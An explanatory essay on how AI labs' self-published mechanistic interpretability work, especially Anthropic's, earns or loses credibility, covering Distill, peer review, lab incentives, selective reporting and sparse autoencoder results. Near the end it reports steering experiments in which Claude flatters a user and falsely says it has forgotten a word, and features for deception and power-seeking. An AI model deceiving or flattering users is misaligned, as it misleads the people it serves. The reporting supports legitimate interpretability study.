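# How AI labs' self-published interpretability findings gain or lose credibility

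## What do AI labs publish about the insides of their models, and in what form?

Mechanistic interpretability is a field of AI research that tries to explain a neural network's behaviour by the computations inside it. Most of its recent work concerns large language models, such as Anthropic's Claude, which produce text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Training adjusts billions of numbers in such a model until it predicts text well, so the model learns its own strategies rather than following rules that people wrote. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) says these strategies "arrive inscrutable to us, the model's developers".

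The companies that build the models do much of this research themselves, and they often publish it on their own websites without peer review. In peer review, independent experts picked by a journal or conference can demand changes to a paper or block it. Anthropic publishes the most this way, usually as long interactive articles. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the start-up Goodfire do it too.

### The basic terms, in one example

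When asked for the capital of the state where Dallas is located, Claude answers "Austin". The answer takes two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin, but "Texas" appears in neither the question nor the reply. Anthropic's researchers looked inside the model to find out whether it works out the middle step internally or memorised the answer after seeing this exact question in training.

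While a model processes text, each of its layers computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. Each list is a vector, an arrow in a space with thousands of dimensions. A feature is a direction in that space that appears to stand for a concept. An activation vector contains some amount of the "Texas" feature, for example, plus amounts of many others. (Sparse autoencoders, described below, are one tool for finding features.) A circuit is a set of connected features that together carry out a computation. In the Dallas case, features for "Dallas is in Texas" feed into features for "the capital of Texas is Austin", and those push the model towards its answer.

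Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) gave early versions of these definitions in *Zoom In*, for networks that classify images. They described directions as well as single neurons because a neuron often responds to several unrelated things. For example, one neuron in the image model InceptionV1 fired for cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. They called their claims about features and circuits "deliberately speculative".

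A probe is a simple classifier that predicts a given property from a model's activations. To build a probe for Texas, a researcher would collect activations from many prompts, label each prompt by whether it concerns a place in Texas, and fit weights *w* and an offset *b* so that *w·x + b* is positive when the activations *x* come from a Texas prompt and negative otherwise. A probe that works shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the model uses it.

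To test whether a model uses a concept, researchers can steer it, which means changing its behaviour by adding a direction to its activations or removing one. In its simplest form, swapping Texas for California replaces the activation *x* with *x − at + ac*, where *t* and *c* are the directions for "Texas" and "California" and *a* sets the strength of the change. When Anthropic's team swapped the Texas concepts for California ones, the model's answer changed from "Austin" to "Sacramento". If the model had memorised the answer without using the intermediate step of identifying the state, the swap should not have changed it.

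This is good evidence about one prompt, but it is harder to say how well it generalizes to other prompts. Anthropic wrote that the method captures only a fraction of the model's computation even on short prompts, that some of the visible mechanisms may be artefacts of the tools, and that a person needs a few hours to understand the circuits behind a prompt of a few dozen words. Researchers also choose which prompts to study and decide when to label a direction "Texas". To trust the result, an outsider has to trust those choices or find someone who has checked them.

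### Conferences, journals and preprints

In machine learning, that checking mostly happens at conferences. Under the rules of NeurIPS (2026), one of the largest, authors submit an anonymous PDF with at most nine pages of main text, plus references and optional appendices. Reviewers may not try to find out who wrote it. An area chair, a researcher who oversees a batch of submissions, makes sure each paper gets adequate reviews and writes a first summary of what the authors most need to address.

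Under the NeurIPS (2026) reviewing guidelines, reviewers give a paper separate scores from 1 to 4 for quality (whether the evidence supports the claims), clarity, significance and originality, and an overall score from 1 to 6. The authors can then reply in up to 10,000 characters per review, but cannot revise the paper during this stage. After a discussion, the area chair recommends a decision and more senior chairs make the final one. If the paper is accepted, the authors get a tenth page, and the conference expects them to address the criticism in the final version. They must also declare their funding and competing interests. NeurIPS publishes the reviews of accepted papers without the reviewers' names.

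The review procedure has gaps that matter for interpretability. Reviewers do not have to read the appendices, which contain much of the evidence in long papers, and NeurIPS encourages authors to submit code but does not require it.

Journals also review papers, but without an annual deadline. An editor sends the paper to reviewers, and the authors can usually revise and resubmit it until the editor accepts or rejects it. NeurIPS (2026) now gives some journal papers a slot at the conference. It picked 88 for December 2026, including 64 from *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, which accepts papers on a rolling schedule.

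A preprint is a paper that its authors make public before peer review, or without ever seeking it. Most machine-learning preprints are on arXiv, a free online archive. Volunteer moderators there quickly check whether each submission is in the right subject category and looks like scholarly work. If nothing seems wrong, according to *Volunteer Moderators*, the moderator "does nothing and the submission gets posted". arXiv now relies on outside peer review to filter review articles and opinion papers in computer science, but The Decoder reported that this change does not affect ordinary research papers. A paper's presence on arXiv is therefore very weak evidence that its findings are right.

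A paper can be both a preprint and a conference submission, since NeurIPS allows authors to post a version under their own names. But NeurIPS warns that "aggressive advertising" of a paper under review may break its anonymity rules. A lab could break those rules by launching a paper under review with a video and a social-media campaign.

### Distill, 2017 to 2021

The interactive research article grew out of an attempt to publish peer-reviewed research without the PDF. Nielsen (2017) announced the new online journal *Distill* in the journal itself on 20 March 2017. Its founding editors, Chris Olah and Shan Carter, worked at Google Brain, then one of Google's AI research groups. Distill's articles ran in the browser, where readers could change a small model's settings and watch what happened. The journal registered with the usual scholarly indexes so that its authors would get academic credit.

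Few journals have made their reviewing as visible as Distill did. Authors put their article in a repository on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and could keep it private at first. An editor decided within a few weeks whether the article suited the journal, then brought in outside reviewers, who typically needed one to three months. All their criticisms went into the repository's issue tracker, which programmers use for bug reports. On publication Distill opened the repository, so anyone could read the reviews and add new objections. If the authors ignored a serious objection, Distill could display it in the margin of the article.

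By August 2018, the journal Distill had published 12 papers and drawn over a million readers. The work was exhausting for its volunteer editors, who were putting 20 to 80 hours into mentoring for a single article (Distill, 2018). They then had to accept or reject work they had helped to shape.

In March 2020 Distill tried a looser format called a "thread", a growing collection of short articles on one topic, with critical comments from experts in neighbouring fields. *Zoom In*, whose six authors all worked at OpenAI, opened the thread on circuits. Distill asked readers to treat its contents as "early stage exploratory research". Authors already in the thread decided which new articles to include, and an uninvolved editor stepped in only if they disagreed.

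On 2 July 2021 Distill's editors announced a one-year break, which later became indefinite. Distill (2021) gave burnout as one reason and the conflict between mentoring and judging as another. The editors were also among the few people who wanted to write interactive articles, and critics saw publishing these in their own journal as a kind of corruption, even when someone independent had made the decision. Most importantly, the editors no longer believed that a journal's name would make institutions take interactive work seriously. They concluded that open-minded institutions did so anyway and that a journal didn't persuade conservative ones.

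The editors advised authors to self-publish, arguing that it is faster and lets authors choose the format. Authors already ask colleagues for comments before submitting a paper, and the editors thought this informal review often gave better feedback than formal peer review, because the authors want it done quickly and the colleagues want to help. They acknowledged that peer review can protect against misinformation and results that nobody can reproduce, but they doubted that it catches many errors and wanted reviewers to concentrate on important or controversial papers.

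The editors' argument is fair for the papers they had in mind. They wrote that for every paper with a strong public interest in accuracy, there are thousands whose audience is "a handful of the same researchers we ask to perform review". By the same reasoning, a lab's announcement about the inner workings of a product that millions of people use belongs with the papers that deserve the closest review. The editors also recommended one-off websites that belong to no single author or institution, so that an article would not sit on anyone's "home turf", but Anthropic adopted the format on its own site.

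### The Transformer Circuits Thread

Less than six months later, on 22 December 2021, *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) opened the Transformer Circuits Thread, the website where Anthropic's interpretability team has since published its main papers. (A transformer is the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models.) All 25 authors were at Anthropic, including Dario Amodei, its chief executive, and Olah, who had joined the company by then and was the contact for correspondence. The site takes its name and look from Distill's thread on circuits. Unlike Distill, it has no independent editor. Anthropic shows drafts to outside readers and publishes some of their comments next to the papers, but those readers cannot stop a paper from appearing.

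A big release today includes much more than a paper. On 6 July 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude has something like a "global workspace". The term comes from a neuroscience theory that explains conscious access by a small shared channel that many brain systems can read. The method behind the claim, the Jacobian lens, measures how a small nudge to the activations at one layer would change the model's output at the current position and later ones. The researchers averaged this effect over a thousand prompts to get one matrix per layer. Applying the matrix to any activation gives a ranked list of words that the model is disposed to say, now or later. Anthropic calls the patterns behind these words the J-space. In one test, which closely resembles the Dallas experiment, Claude has to complete a sentence about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. When the researchers replaced "spider"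 with "ant" in the J-space, its answer changed from 8 to 6.

Anthropic released this finding in several layers on the same day:

| Layer | What it holds | Likely readers |
|---|---|---|
| Technical article on the Thread | Methods, mathematics, all experiments, interactive figures, limitations | Interpretability researchers |
| Blog post on Anthropic's main site | The main experiments in everyday language | Developers, journalists, curious outsiders |
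| Code | An open-source version of the core methods | Researchers who want to rerun or extend them |
| Demo on Neuronpedia, a site for exploring models' insides | The lens at work on open-weight models, which anyone can download | Students, hobbyists, researchers |
| Video and post on X | A few sentences and pictures | The general public, reporters |
| Invited commentary | Assessments by outside experts whom Anthropic chose | Specialists in several fields |

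The technical article, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, is roughly nine times as long as Anthropic's blog post, *A global workspace in language models* (2026), and the wording changes from one format to the next. In the article, the researchers "take no position" on how conscious access relates to subjective experience, and they believe that the lens "only approximately and incompletely captures" the structure they are looking for. The blog post repeats both cautions towards the end, but near the top Anthropic writes without qualification that Claude, when someone asks about its thoughts, "will tell you what's in the J-space". On X, the finding became "We can see Claude silently perform reasoning steps in its head", one of two sentences from the X post that appear in Axios' *Anthropic says Claude has carved out its own space to ponder* (2026). Neither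 sentence includes a caution, so someone who read only those two would not have learned that the lens is approximate.

Most people probably stop at the upper layers. Distill found in 2018 that around 3 per cent of its articles' readers opened the attached notebooks, which let them rerun the experiments in a browser. The few who go deeper can still matter to everyone else, because they write about what they find. Anthropic published two circuit-tracing papers, the source of the Dallas example, in March 2025, and Willison explained them the same day in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, a post on his blog for software developers. A week after the J-space release, *J-Space* (2026), a community article on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, discussed what the release added to earlier claims to read a model's mind and included a small example run on an open model.

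Labs have not always released code with their papers. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a public library and a Neuronpedia page two months after the circuit-tracing papers came out. Both worked on small open-weight models from Google and Meta, but neither provided access to Claude 3.5 Haiku, the model studied in the papers.

### Circuits Updates

The team also uses the Thread to publish "Circuits Updates", which collect small experiments, open problems, job notices and summaries of other groups' research. At the start of each update, the team asks readers to give the results the weight of a colleague's brief, informal remarks at a lab meeting, rather than that of "a mature paper". The wording of this request was the same in January 2024 and June 2026.

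In the January edition of *Circuits Updates* (2024), Anthropic's team described its failure to fully understand even tiny networks that recognise handwritten digits, a result that would have been hard to publish as a paper. The team also listed features from a small language model, comparing its labels for them to "a biologist's field notes", and recommended "ghost grads", a training technique that revives parts of a sparse autoencoder that have stopped responding to any input. The page now carries a notice that the team's views on the technique have changed, and by the April edition the team had stopped using it. Conference papers are rarely corrected so quickly and publicly. The April edition also estimated that there were perhaps 50 full-time jobs in mechanistic interpretability, 17 of them on Anthropic's team, so a large share of the people best able to review Anthropic's work were its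 own employees.

Despite the disclaimer, Anthropic uses such methods on its own models. Its *Circuits Updates* (June 2026) describes a sparse autoencoder that works on the average of a whole turn of conversation instead of on single tokens. In preliminary tests on a small open model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, acting as judge, preferred the new features as a full description of a turn 77 per cent of the time, but they were worse at picking out one turn from ten (74 per cent correct against 95). The researchers justified the method by pointing to existing work on Anthropic's own models, where they use features as probes to monitor transcripts and had used groups of features for the system card of Claude Opus 4.6, the document that reports the model's safety tests.

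### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Goodfire

Other labs use the same formats in different proportions. In 2023, OpenAI published an interactive article on its own site about its attempt to have GPT-4 write explanations for the neurons of an older model. It released its 2024 paper on sparse autoencoders for GPT-4 more conventionally, as a preprint with a blog post, code and a feature viewer, and ICLR, another large machine-learning conference, accepted the paper for 2025. Google DeepMind relies more on preprints, some of which go on to conferences, as its work on "gated" sparse autoencoders did at NeurIPS in 2024. Its interpretability team also posts informal progress reports, similar in purpose to the Circuits Updates, on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety researchers. Goodfire, which sells interpretability tools, publishes much of its research as posts on its company site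 and turns some of it into preprints.

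## Why do labs publicise these findings, and why outside peer review?

No rule requires AI companies to explain publicly how their models work internally, and they could submit a paper to a conference and still post it on their own sites. The labs' stated reasons explain early publication well, but the lack of later review less well. Critics point to commercial and political interests, some documented and others guesses.

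### The reasons the labs give

Much of what interpretability researchers learn is too small for a conference paper. In its April 2024 Circuits Updates, Anthropic described some items as minor points that the team was unlikely to write up as a paper. OpenAI started a blog for such work in December 2025. Its first post, *Hello World*, compares the blog to a lab notebook, for ideas "too early, too narrow, or too fast-moving for a full paper". *Announcing*, a forum post about the launch, is by a member of OpenAI's alignment team, which works on making AI systems do what people intend. The writer had joined OpenAI that January and found more safety research than expected, but much of it was too short or informal for the company's main blog, and there was nowhere else to publish it.

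Other work doesn't fit the format of a conference paper. A nine-page NeurIPS PDF couldn't include all the experiments in the global workspace article or its interactive figures. Labs also want to publish quickly, because they replace their models every few months and peer review can take that long.

The fullest case for self-publication is still the 2021 editorial that Chris Olah and three others drafted to close the journal Distill. They valued self-publication for its speed and freedom of format, and because authors who don't have to fit a journal's scope are freer of other people's tastes. They argued that formal review is slow because authors have the most at stake but little control, while overworked reviewers and editors have no reason to hurry. Olah was writing about a journal, so it is an inference that the same reasoning guides Anthropic's team. If a company relies on informal comments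 from colleagues, as the editors preferred, a colleague who wants to help a friend may be slow to tell them that their main result is wrong.

The labs also say they publish to help other safety researchers. In its 2022 statement *Our approach to alignment research*, OpenAI committed to sharing its alignment research openly "when it's safe to do so", so that every developer could use the best techniques. In *Hello World*, OpenAI says it also wants early criticism of half-formed ideas.

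These are good reasons to publish before peer review, but most don't justify skipping it. A lab can post an interactive article today and submit a shorter version to a conference next month, as OpenAI roughly did with its 2024 paper on sparse autoencoders. The remaining reasons to skip formal review are that it takes researchers' time and that the Distill editors doubt it catches enough errors to be worth it.

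### The interests critics see

Recruitment is the easiest interest to document, because the labs openly advertise jobs in their research publications. Anthropic's April 2024 update began with a notice of open roles from Olah and four colleagues. They had hired ten people in 2023, expected to keep growing into 2025, and invited readers excited about the work to apply. A later item in the same update announced a working group and ended with another invitation. OpenAI's *Hello World* also ended with a hiring notice. Any growing research group needs applicants, and these notices do not show that the wish to attract staff affects what the researchers claim to have found.

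Anthropic's reputation for safety became part of an offer to investors in October 2026. On the cover of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it had to file before selling shares to the American public, Anthropic presents its legal structure as consistent with its commitment to AI safety. It is a public benefit corporation, which must balance its stockholders' financial interests against those of the people it affects and against a stated public purpose. A trust of financially disinterested members can elect a majority of the board, while the founders will hold 50.1 per cent of the votes on most other matters. Interpretability research fits well with this commitment to safety, but the cover does not mention such research, so the link from published findings to the share price is an inference.

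The rest of the filing complicates that inference. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) concluded that Anthropic was playing down both the danger of AI and its own willingness to pay for safety, in order to sound like a normal company. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company also told investors its stance on safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action". Companies list almost every possible risk in these filings, so the warning is weak evidence of how likely Anthropic thinks a backlash is. Still, if investors were the main audience for safety research, the company would probably emphasise safety more when addressing them.

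Critics attacked Anthropic's reputation before the share sale. On 18 November 2026 the Center for AI Safety announced in *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) that it had signed a statement with scientists, legal scholars and technology leaders. The signatories contrasted the company's "safety" branding with its race to build AI that can improve itself. Ten days later, in Fortune's *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, Nolan (2026) described Anthropic as a trillion-dollar public company losing allies who had helped to make it. These disputes are mostly about what Anthropic builds and how it behaves. They don't settle whether its interpretability findings are right, and even a sound finding could serve as branding.

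In 2024, Stephen Casper, a researcher at MIT, worried that "safety washing" might explain Anthropic's interpretability work better than practical safety aims did. He was judging motives from published papers, which are weak evidence because an honest but over-enthusiastic team could have written the same ones. Even a sincere team would still have a conflict of interest. In *Anthropic's Safety Superpower*, published in the business newsletter Stratechery, Thompson (2026) argued that the company's belief in its own commitment to safety gives it licence to favour its business aggressively. If so, the researchers may believe everything they write while the company benefits from it.

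Anthropic says it aims to influence rivals and governments. In October 2026 Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, criticised the company's conduct, including a draft bill that would have overridden significant parts of state AI law. In a reply that Mowshowitz (2026) reproduced in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Dario Amodei described Anthropic's strategy as a "race to the top", in which the company shows that responsible development is possible and so raises the standard for the whole industry. He wrote that this works far better when the company is at the frontier. He listed decisions that had cost Anthropic money, such as its support for SB 53, a Californian AI safety law, and its strict safeguards against help with biological weapons, and pointed out that people could suggest an ulterior motive for each. In Mowshowitz's summary of the list, the item closest to interpretability is the company's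 extensive reports and model cards. But Amodei had already tied interpretability to policy in a 2025 essay on its urgency, which called for transparency rules and export controls on chips.

There is less evidence that labs publicise findings to make their products more appealing. Goodfire's findings also demonstrate the tools it sells. For the larger labs, findings could make a product more appealing by increasing trust in it. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a review of the field, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) expect that understanding AI systems better would help people trust them, and so allow their use where safety or ethics are at stake. A hospital or a bank might well pay for a system it could trust in this way. It is unknown whether any customer has chosen Claude because of an interpretability paper about it.

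### What discourages overclaiming

A lab that oversells its findings risks losing the respect of the few people able to judge them. The field is small, so these are also the people Anthropic most wants to hire. The need to recruit them therefore gives a lab reason to publish striking results but also to avoid false ones. Rival labs have skilled teams and large models on which they can test a competitor's method. They sometimes report failures of methods they had backed themselves, as Google DeepMind's team did with sparse autoencoders in March 2025.

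Anthropic's April 2024 update contains several admissions of this kind:

- Olah and Adam Jermyn wrote that SoLU, the team's earlier attempt to make models easier to interpret, was not the right approach to the problem it addressed.
- Tom Conerly and colleagues reported that their published recipe for training sparse autoencoders often went wrong with large dictionaries. Many features never activated, and many others were nearly identical.
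- Olah and three colleagues briefly tried a new training objective that also took account of each feature's effect on the model's output. At first glance the resulting features were about as good as the old ones, and the team did not consider the test decisive.
- Jack Lindsey checked whether changing a feature disturbs a small model more than a random change of the same size does. He called random changes arguably a weak baseline and added a stronger one. The results generally favoured the features, but he labelled them preliminary.

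In the same update, Tom Henighan compared the field's central assumption, the superposition hypothesis, to the old theory that heat is a weightless fluid called caloric. The hypothesis is that a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions. Henighan thought that researchers might well disprove it. He added that a wrong theory can be worth using, since Sadi Carnot used caloric theory to derive the cycle that still underlies the theory of heat engines.

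This candour is real, but it carries little risk for the lab. Few customers read a technical bulletin, and Conerly's team had a better method to announce along with the faults of the old one. A lab would risk more by saying in a launch video that a well-known finding had failed.

The 2025 review by Sharkey and colleagues is another sign of restraint. Sharkey's co-authors included Joshua Batson and Lindsey of Anthropic, Arthur Conmy and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind and Tom McGrath of Goodfire, alongside academics and critics such as Casper. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, compiled their views for the funder Schmidt Sciences. The group set a demanding standard: people understand a network's decisions only if they can use its mechanisms to predict what it will do, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve some other practical goal. They treated testing an explanation as a separate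 step after proposing it, and noted that current ways of splitting a network into parts lack solid theoretical foundations. They wrote that the field "still has considerable distance to cover" before making satisfactory progress towards most of its goals, which include monitoring AI systems for dangerous reasoning.

Part of the review also covers the social problems that the field has to solve. Access to resources is one reason these problems matter. Training sparse autoencoders on large models takes a lot of computing power, and only Anthropic can examine Claude's internals, so the best-equipped researchers work for companies with an interest in the result. Several of these researchers co-wrote the review, which is a sober assessment of the field. However, a notice in the review says that its contents do not necessarily reflect the views of any single author or employer, so it does not commit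 the labs to the same caution in their own announcements.

### Should labs publish this research at all?

Earlier, AI safety researchers debated whether publishing interpretability research does harm. If understanding a network helps engineers improve it, each published finding may speed up the development of systems that nobody can yet control.

Those who worried about this pointed out that Anthropic, the biggest publisher in the field, builds frontier models and has never promised not to advance them. They took the popularity of Olah's articles in machine-learning courses as a sign that the articles made people better engineers. They also argued that good intentions don't prevent harmful uses, since early research on nuclear fission contributed to the bomb even though the scientists were not working on weapons. One participant guessed that publication norms could change the speed of AI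 progress by about 10 per cent.

Their opponents replied that improving a model is hard even for people who are trying to, so research with another purpose will seldom do it. They said that Olah's work on image models had not produced better image models, and that his explanations of recurrent networks lost their practical value once transformers replaced those networks. They also thought that a norm of secrecy would slow interpretability research, which would be worse for safety overall.

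Neither side had much data. One sceptic offered an even bet that nothing by Olah on interpretability would make the combined top ten if good engineers each listed their ten most useful readings. The opponent would take the other side only at two-to-one odds.

The participants also disagreed about how much a company's interests influence its research teams. One suspected that Anthropic's interpretability team was under pressure to produce insights useful for building stronger models. Another thought that the team chose its own directions and that the company influenced them mostly through hiring and culture. Both were guessing from outside. The working group in the April 2024 update shows that interpretability research and model-building can be closely connected. Its members were to belong to both the interpretability team and the team that does the first, largest stage of Claude's training,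 and to look for designs that make models easier to interpret. The group's aim is safety, but its work involves interpretability researchers in Anthropic's decisions about how to build its models.

The debate affects credibility because it gives labs a respectable reason to withhold findings. OpenAI's promise to share research "when it's safe to do so" leaves the company to judge what is safe. When a lab publishes nothing on a question, outsiders cannot tell whether it found nothing, something dangerous or something embarrassing.

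### The attempts that outsiders do not see

Readers see the findings a lab chose to release but seldom the attempts behind them. This is the gap the OpenAI researcher described after finding more safety research inside the company than expected. The gap affects how much a finding should change a reader's mind, even if every published number is correct.

Suppose that a lab announces that a certain direction in a model's activations makes the model lie. The evidence is a steering experiment, in which removing the direction made the model honest. All the numbers in this example are illustrative. Before hearing the result, the reader thinks that 20 per cent of such claims are true (the prior). If the claim is true, the experiment succeeds 80 per cent of the time (the true-positive rate). If it is false, the experiment still succeeds 10 per cent of the time by luck or through some flaw (the false-positive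 rate). Bayes' theorem gives the probability that the claim is true after one success:

P(true | success) = (0.2 × 0.8) / (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.16 / 0.24 ≈ 67%

Of 100 such claims, 20 are true and 80 are false. Sixteen of the true claims and 8 of the false ones pass the test, so two thirds of the claims that pass are true. One success should therefore raise the reader's confidence in a claim from 20 to 67 per cent.

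Now suppose that the researchers tested the same claim ten times, with different prompts, layers and steering strengths, and published only the best result. The reader has really learned that at least one of ten attempts succeeded. For a true claim this is almost certain. For a false one, the chance is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent. The calculation becomes:

P(true | at least one success in ten) = (0.2 × 1) / (0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.65) ≈ 28%

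The published experiment is the same in both cases, but in the second it should barely change the reader's belief. The table also shows what would happen if the lab disclosed all ten results.

| What the reader knows | Chance of this if the claim is true | Chance of this if it is false | Probability that the claim is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| One test, and it succeeded | 80% | 10% | 67% |
| At least one of ten tests succeeded | almost 100% | 65% | 28% |
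| Exactly eight of ten succeeded | 30% | 0.00004% | over 99.99% |
| Exactly one of ten succeeded | 0.0004% | 39% | under 0.001% |

The last two rows are so extreme because the example treats the ten tests as independent, whereas real attempts on one model with one method share many of the same flaws. If all ten succeeded or failed together, the nine extra attempts would change nothing and the answer would stay at 67 per cent. The real figure is somewhere in between, and an outsider who does not know how many attempts there were cannot work out where.

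What the lab selected from also matters. If the researchers tested ten directions once each and published one that passed, the probability for that direction is still 67 per cent, because it had only one chance to pass. But its success doesn't show that the method usually works. With these numbers, a lab that tries ten directions has a 94 per cent chance of at least one success, although on average only two of the ten are real. And if the lab publishes the direction with the largest effect, that effect will probably look smaller when someone measures it again.

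A lab can correct much of this by reporting how often its method failed. Anthropic did so for circuit tracing in March 2025, writing that the method had given its researchers satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. A reader who knows this can treat the Dallas example as one of the successes rather than a typical case.

Peer review would not solve selective reporting by itself, because conference reviewers see only what authors submit, and academics also leave failed experiments unpublished. Reviewers can at least ask how many prompts the authors tried and make acceptance depend on the answer. When a lab publishes on its own site, outsiders can ask the same question, but the lab does not have to reply.

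## What happened to the sparse autoencoder findings?

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) offer the longest record of how a lab's published interpretability claims hold up over time. Anthropic made large claims about them in 2023 and 2024, and outsiders could test the method by training their own SAEs on open-weight models. By early 2025, several groups had found that much simpler tools did some of the same jobs better. One was Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which had invested heavily in the method.

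### How a sparse autoencoder works

If the superposition hypothesis is right, the researchers' task is to recover a model's overlapping concept directions from its activations.

An SAE is a second, much simpler network that attempts this. It takes an activation vector *x* from the model under study and computes an amount *f* for each feature in its dictionary:

fᵢ = max(0, wᵢ·x + bᵢ)

It then rebuilds the activation by adding up the features' directions *d* in those amounts (plus a fixed offset, left out here):

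x̂ = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Training adjusts all the weights to minimize the following loss, averaged over billions of activations. Each direction has length one.

loss = |x − x̂|² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, which grows with the total activation of the SAE's features and is weighted by λ. Because of the penalty, most features are exactly zero for any given token.

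Suppose that the activation for the word "Dallas" is (3, 4) and the dictionary has three features: "Texas" with direction (1, 0), "city" with direction (0, 1), and "Texan city" with direction (0.6, 0.8). With λ = 0.2, the SAE could describe the activation in these ways, among others:

| Texas | City | Texan city | Reconstruction | Error | Penalty | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 0 | (3, 0) | 16 | 0.6 | 16.6 |
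| 3 | 4 | 0 | (3, 4) | 0 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 0 | 0 | 5 | (3, 4) | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 0 | 0 | 4.9 | (2.94, 3.92) | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

The last row has the lowest loss. Allowing a small error reduces the penalty enough to lower the total, so the SAE slightly understates how strongly the feature is present, a known fault called shrinkage. The loss is also lower with one "Texan city" feature than with separate features for "Texas" and "city", even if the model itself handles the two concepts separately. Training therefore favors short descriptions of the activations, and most of the later disputes are about whether the model also computes with those descriptions.

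A person or another language model proposes a label for each SAE feature after reading the texts on which the feature is most active.

### October 2023: a model with one layer

In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic tried sparse autoencoders on a transformer with a single layer of 512 neurons. They trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features on 8 billion activations and closely studied one with 4,096 features. Their main claim was that the features were much more "monosemantic" (responding to one thing) than the neurons.

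One feature responded to Arabic script. Arabic script made up only 0.13 per cent of the training tokens, but 81 per cent of the tokens that activated the feature and 98 per cent of those that activated it strongly. Removing the feature made the model worse at predicting Arabic characters. When the team trained a second model from a different random start, its sparse autoencoder had a nearly identical feature, whose correlation with the first was 0.91.

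Bricken and colleagues acknowledged that they had picked such features because they were easy to test. For a broader view, Adam Jermyn, a co-author, scored a sample of 162 features and neurons without knowing which were which. The median score for neurons was 0, meaning Jermyn could not even guess what they stood for. The median for features was 12, and the team considered anything above 8 quite interpretable. Scores from a single team member, even one who was blinded, are weak evidence, but an automated test gave a similar result. Claude wrote an explanation of each feature or neuron, then used it to predict which tokens that feature or neuron makes more likely. Its predictions were right 74 per cent of the time for features and 58 per cent for neurons, where chance would give 50.

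The team also measured how much of the layer their dictionary captured. When they replaced the layer's activations with the SAE's reconstructions, the model kept 79 per cent of the improvement in prediction that the layer normally provides. They advised readers to take this number with "a significant grain of salt", partly because they did not think all the features behind it were interpretable.

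One of the team's controls became important later. It tested whether the features reflected patterns in the text rather than anything the model had learned. The team shuffled the entries of the model's weight matrices and trained an SAE on the scrambled network. Many of the resulting features responded to a single token, such as "file", and the researchers could make little sense of the rest. They concluded that training had given the real model a richer structure than the text alone would produce.

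Neel Nanda, then outside Anthropic, published a replication alongside the paper at the team's invitation. Nanda trained an SAE on a different, open one-layer model and wrote that the core results seemed to hold. However, more than half of the features hardly ever fired and had almost the same encoder weights, and Nanda could not work out what they meant. These findings made the replication more useful than praise, though Anthropic had chosen the commenter.

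### The peer-reviewed counterpart

Cunningham, Huben and colleagues had reached similar results independently. Their paper, *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, appeared as a preprint in September 2023, a few weeks before Anthropic's article, and was accepted to ICLR 2024. They studied two open-weight Pythia models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters. Their features scored higher on automated tests of interpretability than neurons, random directions, and directions found by two standard statistical methods, principal and independent component analysis. By changing a few features, they could also alter how a model completed sentences such as "Mary and John went to the shop; John gave a drink to …", and this took fewer changes than it did with principal components.

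Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic credited the work of Cunningham's group and described the two projects as corroborating each other. The papers' claims were about equally strong. Cunningham's group compared more ways of choosing directions and used models that anyone could download, while Anthropic's team compared a trained model with one whose weights were scrambled and let readers browse every feature. Peer review did not visibly change the claims or the main controls, since Cunningham's preprint already contained its comparisons before ICLR's reviewers saw it. The possibility of review may still have encouraged the group to include them. By May 2024, Hoagy Cunningham was a co-author on Anthropic's next large sparse autoencoder paper.

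### May 2024: Claude 3 Sonnet

Nobody knew whether a method that worked on a toy one-layer model would work on a commercial one. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues reported in *Scaling Monosemanticity* on 21 May 2024 that it worked on Claude 3 Sonnet. They trained three SAEs on the model's middle layer, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features.

The features were abstract. One responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures, although the team had trained the SAEs only on text. Another responded to faults in code, such as division by zero. It responded to a misspelt variable name in Python, C and Scheme, but not to the same misspelling in English prose. When the researchers set this feature to three times its highest natural value, the model invented an error message for correct code. When they set it to a strongly negative value and gave the model faulty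 code, the model gave the output the code would have produced without the fault.

The team also found features for deception, power-seeking, flattery and biological weapons. When they turned up the flattery feature, Claude told a user who claimed to have invented the phrase "Stop and smell the roses" that they were an unmatched genius. In another test, the researchers asked Claude to forget a word, and Claude said it had, although it cannot do so. They found a feature for inner conflict among those active just before the reply. When they turned it up, Claude revealed the word and explained that it could not forget it.

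These steering experiments are good evidence that the features affect the output in roughly the way their labels suggest. They are weaker evidence of how complete or exact the dictionary is. The reconstructions left up to 35 per cent of the variance in the activations unexplained. In the largest SAE, 65 per cent of the features never fired on a sample of 10 million tokens, which left about 12 million live ones. Templeton and colleagues thought they were probably still orders of magnitude short of the full set, and that finding every feature with current methods would take more computing power than was used to train Claude.

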